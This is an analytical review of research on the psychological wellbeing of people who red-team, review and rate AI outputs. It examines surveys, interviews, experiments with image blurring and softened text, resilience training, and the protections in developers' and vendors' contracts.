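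About 50 people made about 80 per cent of the attacks, or roughly 620 conversations each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. At four turns per conversation, 620 conversations contain nearly 5,000 replies. Workers considered about 35 per cent of attacks successful, so a typical member of this group of 50 may have got harmful text in more than 200 conversations. This figure is rough because reviewers who later read some of the conversations often disagreed with the attackers about which had succeeded.

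#### Showing the least harmful replies

One version of the model wrote 16 replies each turn, a reward model ranked them by harmfulness, and the worker saw only the two least harmful. If each reply independently had a 50% chance of being harmful and the ranking were perfect, the worker would see a harmful reply in about one turn in 3,900, because at least 15 of the 16 would have to be harmful. With two unranked replies, the worker would see a harmful one in three turns out of four.

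The ranking was imperfect, and workers still got some harmful replies. This version was still the hardest to provoke into giving them, though Ganguli and colleagues thought it often avoided them by being evasive.

Filtering like this could spare red-teamers many exposures, but it depends on earlier exposures, because the reward model was trained on comparisons that workers made during 17,739 attacks on an unfiltered model. The filter also hides 14 of every 16 replies. It therefore suits a developer testing a product that will use the same filter, but not one who wants to know what the underlying model might write.

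The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the model and did not tell them which one they had. But the detailed wellbeing survey was about a different task. If the researchers had also asked about mood after every conversation, they could have measured whether more harmful replies made people feel worse, at least in the short term. Random assignment would have ruled out many of the other explanations that make surveys of moderators hard to interpret.

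### What the wellbeing survey measured

After the attacks, Ganguli and colleagues had Upwork freelancers review 1,000 of the conversations, with three people reading each one. The reviewers rated how successful each attack was and labelled its topic. The survey covered a pool of 15 people, so if they divided the work equally, each read about 200 conversations.

In the survey, participants rated how much the tasks they had just completed made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). The researchers received 49 responses. The average for "upset" was 0.31, and the averages for "hostile", "ashamed", "nervous" and "afraid" were lower. "Attentive" had the highest average, at 1.73, followed by "active" at 1.33.

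These numbers are reassuring, but they come from very few people. An average of 0.31 over 49 responses is a total of about 15 points. Reviewers could have reported being slightly upset in 15 responses and not upset in the other 34, or one reviewer could have chosen the highest or second-highest rating in four surveys while nobody else was upset. The researchers also planned to send the survey after every 100 conversations, so a reviewer who gave up early might never have received one.

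The reviewers also had some reason to be positive, because they were freelancers answering questions from the people who gave them work. One added, "Happy to do more of these."

Ganguli and colleagues also write that red-teamers enjoyed their task and had no significant negative emotions, citing surveys and informal feedback, but they give no scores for red-teamers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* says Anthropic gave red-teamers several measures of wellbeing, but the published scores are for the review task. A few reviewers may also have red-teamed, since both groups included people from Upwork, but the Mechanical Turk workers, who made up 95 per cent of the red team, did no reviewing.

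#### Protections for the two groups

The researchers took advice from industry professionals who had worked on the safety of people exposed to harmful content. The researchers also warned everyone about the material, suggested regular breaks and encouraged people to alternate this work with less harmful tasks. Red-teamers chose their own topics and could avoid any that troubled them.

Reviewers had no such choice, so they saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it. They earned at least $20 an hour regardless of how many conversations they finished, and they shared a Slack channel with each other and the researchers. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which gave them a reason to hurry. Some reused a single template for insults many times.

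All the reviewers had these protections, so their low scores could mean that the work was mild or that the protections made it bearable.

### Red-teamers at technology companies

In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (*AURA*, 2024) surveyed 67 people whose jobs involved moderating content, labelling data or red teaming, and interviewed 22. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft. More than three quarters of the survey respondents were full-time employees, and more than half had been in their roles for at least two years.

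Only nine of the 67 did any red teaming, and five of those nine also labelled data or moderated content. Six of the seven interviewees who did red teaming also did other work. If someone who did both slept badly, the cause could as easily be the other work as the red teaming.

Most respondents spent far more time on content than the red-teamers did. About 61 per cent of the whole sample reviewed or generated content for 30 to 40 hours a week, and the median respondent spent 3.5 hours a day on it without a break. For red-teamers, the medians were 15 hours a week and 1.5 hours without a break.

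Across the whole sample, respondents rated their sleep 3.46 out of 5 on average, between fair and good. Those with more weekly hours of exposure slept worse (the correlation was 0.36), as did those who worked longer without a break (0.43). Weekly hours statistically account for about 13 per cent of the variation in sleep quality, and unbroken stretches for about 18 per cent. Some of this could be an effect of long hours in any job, and because most respondents were moderators, the results are weak evidence about red teaming.

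Respondents also said how often they had nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts. The average was 2.56 on a seven-point scale, which Zhang and colleagues describe as rare. But answers varied widely (standard deviation 1.61), so some people must have had these symptoms much more often than average. Two respondents said they kept going over past decisions outside work and felt guilty about them. Another could no longer bear films, stories or podcasts about severe violence or crimes against children. These people were not necessarily red-teamers.

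All respondents had access to professional support such as therapy. Five of the nine red-teamers used it, compared with 43 of the other 58 people. Red-teamers may have needed it less, and one interviewee said that the work had not affected them enough to join. But people may also leave a service unused because they are ashamed, short of time or unaware of it, and another interviewee said that wellbeing sessions were not open to vendors' staff. Gillespie and colleagues make a similar point about the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, where nobody used the on-call therapists and organisers took this as a sign that the event was safe.

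### Provoking harm and reviewing it

Ganguli and colleagues thought reviewing could be riskier than red teaming, because reviewers read harmful conversations they had no part in writing. Gillespie and colleagues stress a danger specific to provoking harmful outputs. Both concerns are reasonable, since the two tasks expose people to different things.

Red-teamers usually have some idea of what is coming, and those who choose their own topics can avoid whatever disturbs them most. Reviewers have less control and may be taken by surprise, so they might be more likely to feel shock or fear. Red-teamers might be more likely to feel guilt or shame, because they had to think of a way to get the harmful output. The Anthropic survey included a question about shame, but its respondents were reviewers, who had little reason to feel any because they had not asked for the output.

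Preparing an attack can immerse a red-teamer more deeply in harmful material than reading the model's outputs would. Zhang and colleagues interviewed someone who read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers use language, then shared what they learned with their team. Counting only the harmful outputs that such a person sees would leave out what they read beforehand and the effort of thinking like someone they despise.

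#### Why success can feel bad

Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves. This finding rests on workers' accounts, not a measure of their skill. It is plausible, because moderators who improve at their job remove more abuse, which most people can be proud of, while red-teamers who improve produce more of it, and the benefit comes later, if the developer fixes the fault. Gillespie and colleagues quote a red-teamer's suggested motto for the profession: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." People who believe this may come to see their talent as a character flaw.

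*When Testing AI Tests Us* connects this with a psychological theory from the 1980s that people become distressed when they seem to differ from the person they think they ought to be. A red-teamer who values kindness but spends the day thinking up cruel things fits this description. The theory implies that red-teamers should be less distressed if they see the work as protecting users, and more distressed if they never learn whether anyone fixed the problems they found.

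One interviewee in Zhang and colleagues' study worked from a prepared list of prompts and found it reassuring to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this." The interviewee still read the outputs, so the relief must have come from not having written the prompts. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning red-teamers to write their own prompts or run someone else's, with similar outputs in both groups, and comparing how guilty they felt afterwards.

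Some evidence weighs against treating moral injury as the central harm. When Zhang and colleagues presented eleven challenges to 14 content workers in workshops, moral injury was among the three that participants agreed with least. They agreed much more strongly that the work causes psychological and physical symptoms. However, only one participant identified as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer. The others were mostly moderators, designers and annotators, who rarely have to provoke harmful outputs.

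### Comparing red-teamers with actors and photographers

*When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that red teaming threatens mental health. It divides the job into four activities and compares each with a profession whose risks are better known, but it offers no new measurements.

| What red-teamers do | Comparable profession | Effect on some people in that profession |
|---|---|---|
| Play a malicious person | Actors | A character's thoughts or nightmares carry over into their own lives |
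| Imagine how people could come to harm | Therapists | Compassion fatigue, a loss of feeling for others |
| Document harmful outputs | War photographers | Trauma from what they have recorded |
| Review harmful material again and again | Content moderators | Distress and intrusive thoughts |

Actors are probably the most useful comparison, because they too know that the harm is not real. Some who played depressed or seriously ill patients to train medical staff began to have similar symptoms in daily life. But an actor has to convey a character's feelings convincingly, perhaps for weeks, while a red-teamer may only need to write a convincing request before switching personas. The patients were also sympathetic characters rather than people to fear or despise.

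Therapists and war photographers are weaker comparisons, because they deal with real victims and photographers may be in danger themselves. The paper also cites studies of American veterans, in which those who had killed someone had more PTSD symptoms than others who had seen similar amounts of violence. This supports the idea that taking part in harm can do more damage than witnessing it. But killing a person is so unlike typing a prompt that the size of the effect cannot be applied to red-teaming.

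Researchers have already documented harm in all four professions. A fairer test would include jobs in which people imagine cruelty but might not be harmed by it, such as writing crime novels. Without such cases, the argument shows several ways red teaming could hurt people, but not how likely any of them is.

The paper also overstates the existing evidence. It says that red-teamers report nightmares and symptoms of PTSD, citing Zhang and colleagues and press coverage. Zhang and colleagues asked about symptoms that often accompany PTSD, but they found that nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, and their survey included only nine red-teamers.

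#### A first-person account

*When Testing AI Tests Us* opens with a passage by Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote about their own red teaming in the Boston Globe in January 2024. They describe a gruesome image they expected to remember "for way too long" and say the work "takes a deep emotional toll".

Selinger and Leong's account is useful because they did the work and knew that a model had produced what they saw. It suggests that knowing this does not always stop an image from staying in the mind. But people who feel a job has hurt them have more reason to write about it than people who feel fine. Selinger and Leong were also predicting what they would remember, and only a later follow-up could show whether they were right.

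*When Testing AI Tests Us* recommends stronger research, including randomised trials of ways to protect red-teamers and studies that follow red-teamers and a comparison group over time. Such research would provide much better evidence than any analogy.

### Newer interviews in China

AI developers appear to have published no comparable wellbeing survey of their red-teamers or reviewers since 2022. Independent researchers have added some evidence, mostly from interviews. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it at technology companies, at universities and on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience.

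Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One red-teamer said that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health", and another felt partly to blame for the harm to colleagues' mental health. A third described long labelling sessions as exhausting. He pointed out that people label harmful content partly to train automated tools that are supposed to spare them this work.

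One woman said her managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Men who were uncomfortable with it had changed jobs or left, including one who said it had affected his sex life. Managers regarded women as more stable and less likely to quit. If a company gives the worst material to people it expects to stay, a low resignation rate is poor evidence that the material is harmless. However, only two of the 17 interviewees were women, and most of this account comes from one of them, so it may describe a single workplace.

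According to the interviews, success can also feel bad because colleagues may not welcome it. Many companies test a product only when it is nearly finished, so fixing a serious fault is expensive. One red-teamer's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Another's managers were furious when the team broke into a weather system, and they ordered the team to stop. Such pressure could make people unhappy at work even if they never saw anything disturbing, so a survey of red-teamers' distress should include questions about their managers as well as their exposure.

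Ren and colleagues conclude that red teaming generative AI carries more severe psychological risks than testing traditional software. That is likely for people who handle violent or sexual images, but they did not interview software testers for comparison, so their study cannot show how large the difference is.

### Why the results differ

The two surveys' numbers conflict less than the descriptions do. The Anthropic reviewers reported little distress, and the people Zhang and colleagues surveyed, on average, slept fairly well and rarely had nightmares. Both results could hold even if a minority of people suffered considerably. Interviews are more likely to reveal such cases, because an interviewee can describe in detail what an average would hide.

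| | Survey by Ganguli and colleagues | Survey by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15 reviewers | 67 content workers, including 9 red-teamers |
| Employment | Freelancers | Mostly full-time employees |
| Amount of work | About 200 conversations each, if evenly divided | Median of 15 hours a week for red-teamers |
| Control over material | Could preview and skip conversations | Depended on the job |
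| Main questions | Feelings about the tasks just completed | Sleep, nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts |

Duration probably explains a good deal. The busiest of Anthropic's red-teamers had about 620 conversations. Crowdworkers could finish at least ten an hour, so the project would have taken that person at most about 62 hours. The median red-teamer in the later survey would reach that total in just over four weeks, and many respondents had been in their jobs for years. If harm builds up with repeated exposure, people could enjoy a short project but be harmed by doing the same work for years.

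Freedom to choose topics may matter as much. In the Anthropic study, the more common topics included discrimination, hate speech, violence and bullying, while child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were less common. A company that needs to know how its model handles child abuse cannot rely on red-teamers choosing to test it. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that the job meant generating and sifting through sexual content, child endangerment, violence and racism.

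Whether people are crowdworkers or employees affects who remains to answer researchers' questions. Crowdworkers who dislike a task can stop, but they lose the income from it. Most of Anthropic's red-teamers did relatively few conversations, and nobody knows whether they stopped because they were upset, bored or busy with better-paid work. Employees may have to continue with a task they hate because refusing could endanger their job. The most badly affected employees may still eventually leave, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may over-represent people who persevered.

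Recruitment could have biased the results in either direction. Anthropic chose reviewers who already had a close relationship with its researchers, which may have made the reviewers happier and also less willing to complain. Zhang and colleagues found participants through companies and personal contacts, and then asked for volunteers. People with strong feelings about their working conditions may have been more willing to spend an hour discussing them.

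The two surveys also measured different things. A survey of mood straight after work would miss delayed effects, since a reviewer can be attentive and cheerful during a task and still have a distressing image come back a month later. A survey of symptoms might miss distress that fades by evening. Neither would necessarily detect moral injury, which may appear as a changed opinion of oneself rather than as fear or lost sleep.

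### People who only compare outputs

Raters who compare ordinary outputs and only sometimes see a harmful one have been studied even less than red-teamers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that direct evidence on strain among preference raters remains limited. Anthropic's reviewers may be the nearest equivalent, because they read and scored conversations that other people had started. But they were warned and could skip conversations, while many raters see harmful outputs without warning.

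Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest two ways raters could come under strain. They may see distressing material during preference collection itself, for instance when a user's prompt is about abuse or self-harm. They may also alternate between rating and safety labelling for the same vendor, and carry the effects of one task into the other.

They also hypothesise that strain could change raters' answers, because people under sustained stress come to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional approval. Suppose raters make 20 per cent of their judgments under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more sympathetic response. The overall preference for that response then rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points. If raters would otherwise have been evenly divided, 53 per cent of judgments now favour it, and the reward model learns to score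 it about 0.12 points higher.

Collecting more judgments under the same conditions would not remove this bias, because the new ones would lean the same way. Shared conditions would also make the bias harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1, their answers provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these figures as illustrations, and nobody has yet shown that the effect exists.

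Developers and vendors that record who judged which outputs and when could check whether a rater's preferences change after a run of disturbing prompts, without asking raters anything. To be convincing, the check would have to account for tiredness, new instructions and changes in the kind of prompt, ideally by giving raters the prompts in random order. Outsiders usually cannot do this, because public datasets rarely include raters' histories.

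A change in raters' preferences would be a warning sign, but stable preferences would not prove that they are well, because someone can be very distressed and still choose the better of two summaries.

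## Tests of measures meant to protect reviewers

Companies can try to protect people who review harmful material by changing what appears on the screen, giving them breaks, or offering training and counselling. Researchers have tested several of these measures, mostly for a single session, and many tests found no benefit. People often believed a measure had helped them even when their mood was no better than other participants'.

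The most convincing tests assign people to a measure at random, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Comparing the same people before and after a change can't separate the change's effect from the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime. A survey can show that people who use a service feel better than those who don't, but they may have felt better to begin with.

### Blurred and greyscale images

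In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) had workers from Mechanical Turk test five ways of blurring images. Each worker sorted three sexual, three violent and three harmless images. Some workers saw a fixed blur. Others could reduce a strong blur with a slider, click to uncover small areas permanently, or hover the mouse over an area to uncover it briefly. Afterwards, workers said whether they would feel emotionally drained if this were their job.

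| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel drained |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium fixed blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong fixed blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Strong blur with slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to uncover | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to uncover | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

Fixed blurring made workers less accurate, so a company that used it would probably need other people to check their work. Workers who could uncover the image were about as accurate as those who saw it unblurred, and no design significantly changed how long the task took. The hover group scored significantly lower than the group with no blur on a six-question exhaustion scale. The slider group reported significantly more positive feelings, but negative feelings barely differed between designs. Das and colleagues recommend the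 hover design.

The evidence for blurring is fairly weak. Workers tried the task for about 15 minutes and then predicted how doing it as a job would feel. Das and colleagues do not say that they assigned workers to designs at random, and their percentages are consistent with groups of only 30 to 38 people. They made 30 comparisons, testing five designs against the unblurred images on six measures of wellbeing, so one or two could look significant by chance. They also removed ambiguous images, which a moderator would most need to see clearly. They counted clicks and mouse movements but did not report how much of each image people uncovered, so the reduction in exposure is unknown.

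Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, studied moderators at Google. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then 76 moderators reviewed greyscale images and 37 reviewed blurred ones for two more weeks. Positive mood improved in the greyscale group and worsened in the blur group, while negative mood did not change in either. Moderators using greyscale still flagged the most violent images effectively. Those using the blur could hover over an image to see the original, but they found the extra step irritating. The study's great strength is that it tested real moderators at their normal work. However, no group continued with unaltered images, so the greyscale result could reflect milder material in those two weeks or the moderators' expectation that greyscale would help.

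Later research makes that explanation more plausible. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, note that Meta lets its moderators blur or greyscale images, and cite new experiments that found no protective effect from either. In the first, 309 online workers were randomly assigned to judge original, blurred or greyscale versions of the same 32 images, most of them disturbing. Mood and anxiety worsened about equally in all three groups. The groups also had similar numbers of unwanted memories of the images while reading something else for five minutes afterwards. People who saw blurred images reported trying hard to imagine the missing details, which may have undone some of the benefit of blurring.

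In the second experiment, 365 workers chose which version of the images to view. Seventy per cent chose the originals, and about half of these said they did so to judge accurately. Among those who chose greyscale, two thirds said it softened the images, but their mood worsened about as much as other people's. A company that asked its moderators only whether they liked greyscale would therefore conclude that it worked.

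These experiments applied one setting to every image, so they don't rule out a benefit from uncovering each image bit by bit, as in the hover design. Stronger alterations may also help. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* tested six techniques for people moderating videos and found that making the footage look like a cartoon significantly reduced negative emotions. This filter might suit a rater checking whether an AI-generated video follows a request, but not one judging how realistic the video looks.

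### Softened and hidden text

Blurring is harder to apply to text, which upsets people through its meaning. *HateBuffer* reports an experiment on alternatives in which 80 people each read 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful, and decided which to delete. The researchers divided them into four groups of 20, balanced for age, gender and sensitivity to hate speech:

- The first group read the original comments.
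- The second saw a grey cover over the name of whoever the comment attacked.
- The third read milder wording in place of offensive phrases.
- The fourth saw both changes and could click to reveal the original words.

All four groups agreed with the dataset's labels on about 75 to 80 per cent of comments, and the third and fourth groups caught slightly more of the hateful ones. The groups did not differ in mood or fatigue after the task, but in interviews participants described the changes as a buffer that gave them time to prepare for the hateful content.

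The changes may have had an effect too small for this experiment to find. With 20 people in each group, it could reliably detect only large differences, of around 0.9 standard deviations. The task took no more than an hour, and only 11 of the 80 participants had ever moderated anything. The interviews may also have revealed a benefit that the questionnaires did not cover, such as feeling less influenced by the commenters' prejudices.

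Participants who read altered comments also rated them as less hateful. This matters little to a moderator who only has to delete or keep a comment, but it could be a serious problem in AI training. If raters score softened text for severity, the reward model learns to underrate the severity of the original. Raters who compare two outputs for tone can't use softened text.

Softening the comments also depended on people reading offensive text beforehand. People had already marked the offensive phrases in the dataset, and two of the researchers chose three of the ten paraphrases that a language model had written for each comment. A developer with a stream of new outputs would need a model to do the marking and choosing as well.

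A summary could warn readers without changing the text. *HateBuffer* cites research in which people who had received hostile replies online read a summary before deciding whether to read the replies. They said they felt less affected when they knew what was coming. However, they were the targets of the hostility and were free not to read it. Anthropic's reviewers had previews of conversations in 2022, but nobody compared them with reviewers who had none. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) proposes using AI to transform only the harmful parts of a post, according to what bothers the reader. The method is designed for platform users, who can accept losing some detail more easily than a person whose job is to judge the post.

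### Breaks with pleasant images

*Awe Versus Aww* tested whether cute or awe-inspiring images could reduce stress during breaks from a simulated task moderating text that contained sexism, racism and threats. According to Savio and colleagues, the images did not help, and people with at least two years' moderation experience reported higher stress. The researchers suggested compassion fatigue as the reason. People who have lost some feeling for others may benefit little from seeing a cute animal.

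McDonough and colleagues write that the images increased experienced moderators' stress. *Awe Versus Aww* itself is more cautious. It says that people who had moderated for longer had a stronger negative experience, and that this accumulation probably cancelled most of the images' effect. Experienced moderators might therefore have found the task more stressful regardless of what they looked at during breaks. Researchers can assign images at random but not years of experience, so the result gives reason to doubt that pleasant images protect long-serving staff, but it is weaker evidence that the images harm them.

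Results for video were better. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* found that positive videos, such as landscapes and baby animals, significantly reduced negative emotions when shown between clips of car accidents. This may be because accidents are easier to put out of mind than abuse aimed at a group the moderator belongs to, or because people new to the work respond better to such videos. Both experiments tested what people looked at during a break, so neither shows whether longer or more frequent breaks would help. That is probably the more important question for a rater with a daily quota.

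### Resilience training at TaskUs

Savio and colleagues' study of new moderators at TaskUs is the longest test of any protective measure. Licensed mental health professionals and trained coaches ran regular sessions during paid working time, and attendance was 80 to 90 per cent. Moderators used role play, games and discussion to practise skills such as calming the nervous system, thinking flexibly and changing how they talked to themselves. The company surveyed its staff every six months from May 2022 to November 2023.

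Savio and colleagues had first and second surveys from 311 moderators, but third surveys from only 131. The table gives the averages for those 131. Higher scores are worse for the first two measures and better for the others.

| Measure | Possible scores | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress | 10–50 | 20.19 | 20.44 | 21.16 |
| Burnout | 10–50 | 16.85 | 17.66 | 18.02 |
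| Satisfaction from helping others | 10–50 | 45.18 | 44.56 | 43.63 |
| Resilience | 0–40 | 35.74 | 35.14 | 34.87 |

Burnout rose from 16.85 to 18.02, while satisfaction and resilience fell. The abstract says that all three showed a "small yet significant decline", which could be read as meaning that burnout fell. The changes were small, at about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation, and average burnout and secondary traumatic stress stayed in the questionnaire's low range. The abstract also describes an 18-month follow-up, but that is how long the surveys ran. The study followed each of the 131 moderators for about eleven months, from just over two months into the job at their first survey to about thirteen and a half months at their third.

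Savio and colleagues also report that general stress did not change significantly. They added the stress questionnaire late, and nobody completed it at both the first and third stages, so they could compare only neighbouring stages. The group average rose from 11.95 to 13.78 to 15.07 on a scale from 0 to 40, moving from the low range into the moderate one. Different people answered at each stage, which may account for some of the rise, but the figures poorly support the paper's statement that stress remained unchanged.

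#### Why stable scores do not show that the training worked

The program mainly aimed to prevent secondary traumatic stress, and scores for that stress did not change significantly. Savio and colleagues call this a critical finding that underlines the program's "protective effect", though they concede elsewhere that they cannot draw firm conclusions about cause because the study had no control group.

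The scores might have been just as stable without any training, especially as TaskUs screens applicants for psychological risk. Moderators had already worked for about two months on average before the first survey, so the starting score would include any harm from the first weeks. The change in scores was not statistically significant, but from the reported statistics, the average change among the 131 could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 2.7.

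Another problem is that the 180 people without a third survey started out somewhat worse off than the 131 who completed it. Their average scores, calculated from the figures for the whole group and for the 131, were higher for both secondary traumatic stress (21.8, compared with 20.2) and burnout (18.0, compared with 16.9). By the second survey, their burnout score had reached 19.4, compared with 17.7 for the 131. Some of the 180 had joined too late for a third survey, but the pattern is what one would expect if people who were struggling were more likely to leave or stop answering.

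Savio and colleagues use earlier studies of distressed moderators in place of a control group. Those studies gave different questionnaires to people doing different work for other employers, so a difference in results is weak evidence of the training's effect. All the researchers worked for TaskUs, which sells moderation services and benefits if clients believe that its staff are safe. They had no role in running the program, and they report the unfavourable figures in their tables, but an outside team would be better placed to judge the program.

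They argue that a control group would have been unethical because it would deny some moderators a necessary protection. This assumes that the program protects people, which a trial would need to test. A company could run a trial without withholding the program from anyone by choosing at random which teams start first or, as Savio and colleagues suggest, by comparing two programs. It is also unclear whether an earlier version of the training protected moderators. In a study also conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic, burnout and secondary traumatic stress were stable over moderators' first three months, while resilience and satisfaction fell slightly.

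#### A single technique

A single coping technique is much easier to test than a whole program. One such technique, from guides for journalists who handle traumatic images, is to imagine a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. The idea is reasonable, because a review of 100 studies found that people generally feel less upset when they mentally distance themselves from something.

McDonough and colleagues randomly assigned 100 online workers to imagine the glass while judging 32 images, most of them graphic, and 102 to judge the same images without imagining it. The first group described how the glass would look on their own desk and got three reminders during the task. Imagining the glass made no detectable difference to mood, anxiety or unwanted memories. The experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, but it could have missed a smaller benefit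 or one that comes only with practice. McDonough and colleagues advise against recommending the technique to moderators.

### Debriefing and wellbeing services

In group debriefing, people talk together about distressing experiences at work, with a facilitator. In *Secondary distress in violence researchers*, Grundlingh, Knight and colleagues (2017) tested it on 53 researchers in Uganda who were interviewing children about violence. They randomly assigned 26 of the researchers to attend three debriefings of 90 to 120 minutes, and the other 27 to watch light-hearted films at the same times.

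Average distress hardly changed, shifting by 0.23 points on a 20-question scale in both groups. With so few people, debriefing could still have been about one point better or worse than films. The interviewing had not made the researchers more distressed overall, so there was little distress for debriefing to prevent. Because the other group had films and company, the trial can't show whether both activities helped or neither did. According to the paper, the interviews lasted about five weeks, but the dates it gives for the two surveys are only 24 days apart.

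Support from managers looked more promising. Researchers who felt well supported had about a tenth of the odds of high distress at the end. That estimate is very imprecise. Support was also not randomly assigned, so people who were already coping well may have rated their managers more favorably. The researchers met real victims in their interviews, which makes them only loosely comparable to most AI raters.

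Most companies that offer support rely on counselling or similar services, and the evidence on these comes from surveys. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used their employer's wellbeing services had lower secondary trauma scores, but not significantly lower distress or better general wellbeing. The trauma result only just passed the usual threshold for significance, and the distress result only just missed it. An earlier survey by the same research group found no link between using services and mental health.

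Such surveys could underestimate a good service, because the people who feel worst have the most reason to use it. They could also overestimate a poor one if severely affected moderators avoid it or resign. When Spence and DeMarco asked about benefits, 61 per cent of moderators said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40 per cent thought it had improved their mental health. Feeling heard has value in itself, but the experiments on greyscale and softened text give reason not to treat people's impressions of a measure as proof that it reduces harm.

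Moderators who worried that what they said might not stay private had more distress and secondary trauma, and lower wellbeing. This link was much stronger than the one between using services and good mental health. The worry may keep people from speaking frankly, distress may make people more suspicious, or the worry may be a sign of a bad employer. Under any of these explanations, an independent counselling service that reports nothing about individuals to the company would be a sensible precaution, though nobody has tested whether it improves moderators' health.

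### How far the causal evidence extends

| Measure | Type of test | Period | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blur or greyscale | Random assignment | One session | None found |
| Imagined bulletproof glass | Random assignment | One session | None found |
| Group debriefing | Random assignment, compared with films | 24 days to 5 weeks | No more than films |
| Softened or hidden text | Balanced groups | Up to an hour | None measured, though people felt protected |
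| Cartoon filter or positive videos | Controlled experiments | During moderation tasks | Less negative emotion |
| Blur that people can uncover | Separate groups | About 15 minutes | Less expected exhaustion with the hover design |
| Greyscale for working moderators | Before and after | 4 weeks | More positive mood |
| Resilience training | Follow-up without a control group | About 11 months | Unknown |
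| Wellbeing services | Survey at one time | None | Unclear |

The best causal evidence of a benefit is that cartoon filters and positive videos help people feel better while moderating video. No experiment shows that any measure prevents illness over months or years of work. All of these tests used moderators, online workers or people in other jobs, so applying their results to AI raters and red-teamers requires inference.

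Many other measures are supported only by recommendations. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021) reviewed wellness programs and tools for moderators, drawing partly on other jobs that involve trauma, and proposed best practices. Rotation between tasks, limits on daily exposure, previews, a right to skip and warnings before people accept a task all seem reasonable, but researchers do not appear to have compared reviewers who have them with similar reviewers who don't. Limits on exposure have the most direct rationale, because they reduce how much harmful material a person sees instead of softening its effects. Warnings and a right to skip would be worth offering for the sake of consent, even if a trial found no effect on mood.

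## What contracts, pay records and company policies show

Most raters work for vendors, so they have exposure limits, counselling and a right to skip tasks only if the vendors provide these protections. Google gives its suppliers detailed standards on all three, while Anthropic and OpenAI publish much less. Payslips, surveys and interviews describe low pay, unpaid waiting and vague warnings. They also show that workers can lose money by avoiding material that upsets them.

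### What developers promise

Under Google's wellness standards, suppliers should mention sensitive material in job descriptions and give examples of it in interviews. Moderators should review such material for no more than five hours a day, and should get extra paid breaks and pay for the full shift. They should have access to individual counselling sessions of at least 45 minutes and an assistance programme for at least six months after they leave.

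The five-hour limit does not cap how many items a moderator sees. At two minutes each, a moderator could still review 150 a day. An earlier limit at Google was four hours, according to Android Central's *YouTube moderators have to acknowledge growing risk of PTSD*.

The right to refuse sensitive material is also limited. Suppliers should acknowledge a request to opt out within one business day, and the request should not affect a person's pay, ratings or job opportunities. But suppliers only have to consider moving the person to other work.

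Many raters may fall outside the standards, which cover only people who review sensitive material and have a Google badge or access to Google's systems. Suppliers decide whether to apply the standards to other workers whose exposure varies. Rachel Sawyer, the Google rater who says she had no warning, might not have qualified until flagging harmful outputs became her whole job. The standards are undated and may have been written after her experience.

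The table compares Google's rules, Anthropic's clause on crowdworkers, and the terms OpenAI believed its Kenyan vendor, Sama, was offering in 2021 and 2022.

| Protection | Google's rules for suppliers | Anthropic's clause | OpenAI's understanding of Sama's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay floor | Legal minimum | "Fair and ethical" pay, amount not public | None stated |
| Warning | In job descriptions and interviews | Not in the clause | Special training for sensitive material |
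| Right to refuse without loss | Yes, but no guarantee of other work | Not in the clause | Yes |
| Exposure limit | Five hours a day | Not in the clause | Yes, amount not public |
| Counselling | Individual and group | Not in the clause | Individual |
| Duty on vendors | Carry out the standards | Follow Anthropic's wellness standards | Manage pay and mental health support |
| Audit | Periodic review by Google | Not in the clause | None stated |

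The pay floor comes from Google's general code for suppliers, which requires only the wages and benefits mandated by law. Google used to make its US suppliers pay at least $15 an hour and offer health insurance, but it dropped these rules, according to the trade publication BTW Media. Google also restricted vendors' and temporary workers' access to its internal systems. This could mean the wellness standards cover fewer people, since they apply only to those with a badge or systems access.

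In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic promises to use only data work platforms that share its belief in fair pay, keep workplaces safe and follow its wellness standards. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, reproduces the wording. An earlier version of the related contract, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, required vendors to meet the standards' minimum expectations but only to "consider" the best practices.

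*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. To earn the point for data workers, a developer has to disclose the workers' pay, any country where at least a quarter of them are located, and their protections, or disclose that it does not know. Anthropic got no point because it gave no information on pay, although the assessors found significant information about protections. OpenAI disclosed nothing on pay, location or protections, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. The index scores only disclosure, so OpenAI's raters could have good conditions that outsiders cannot check.

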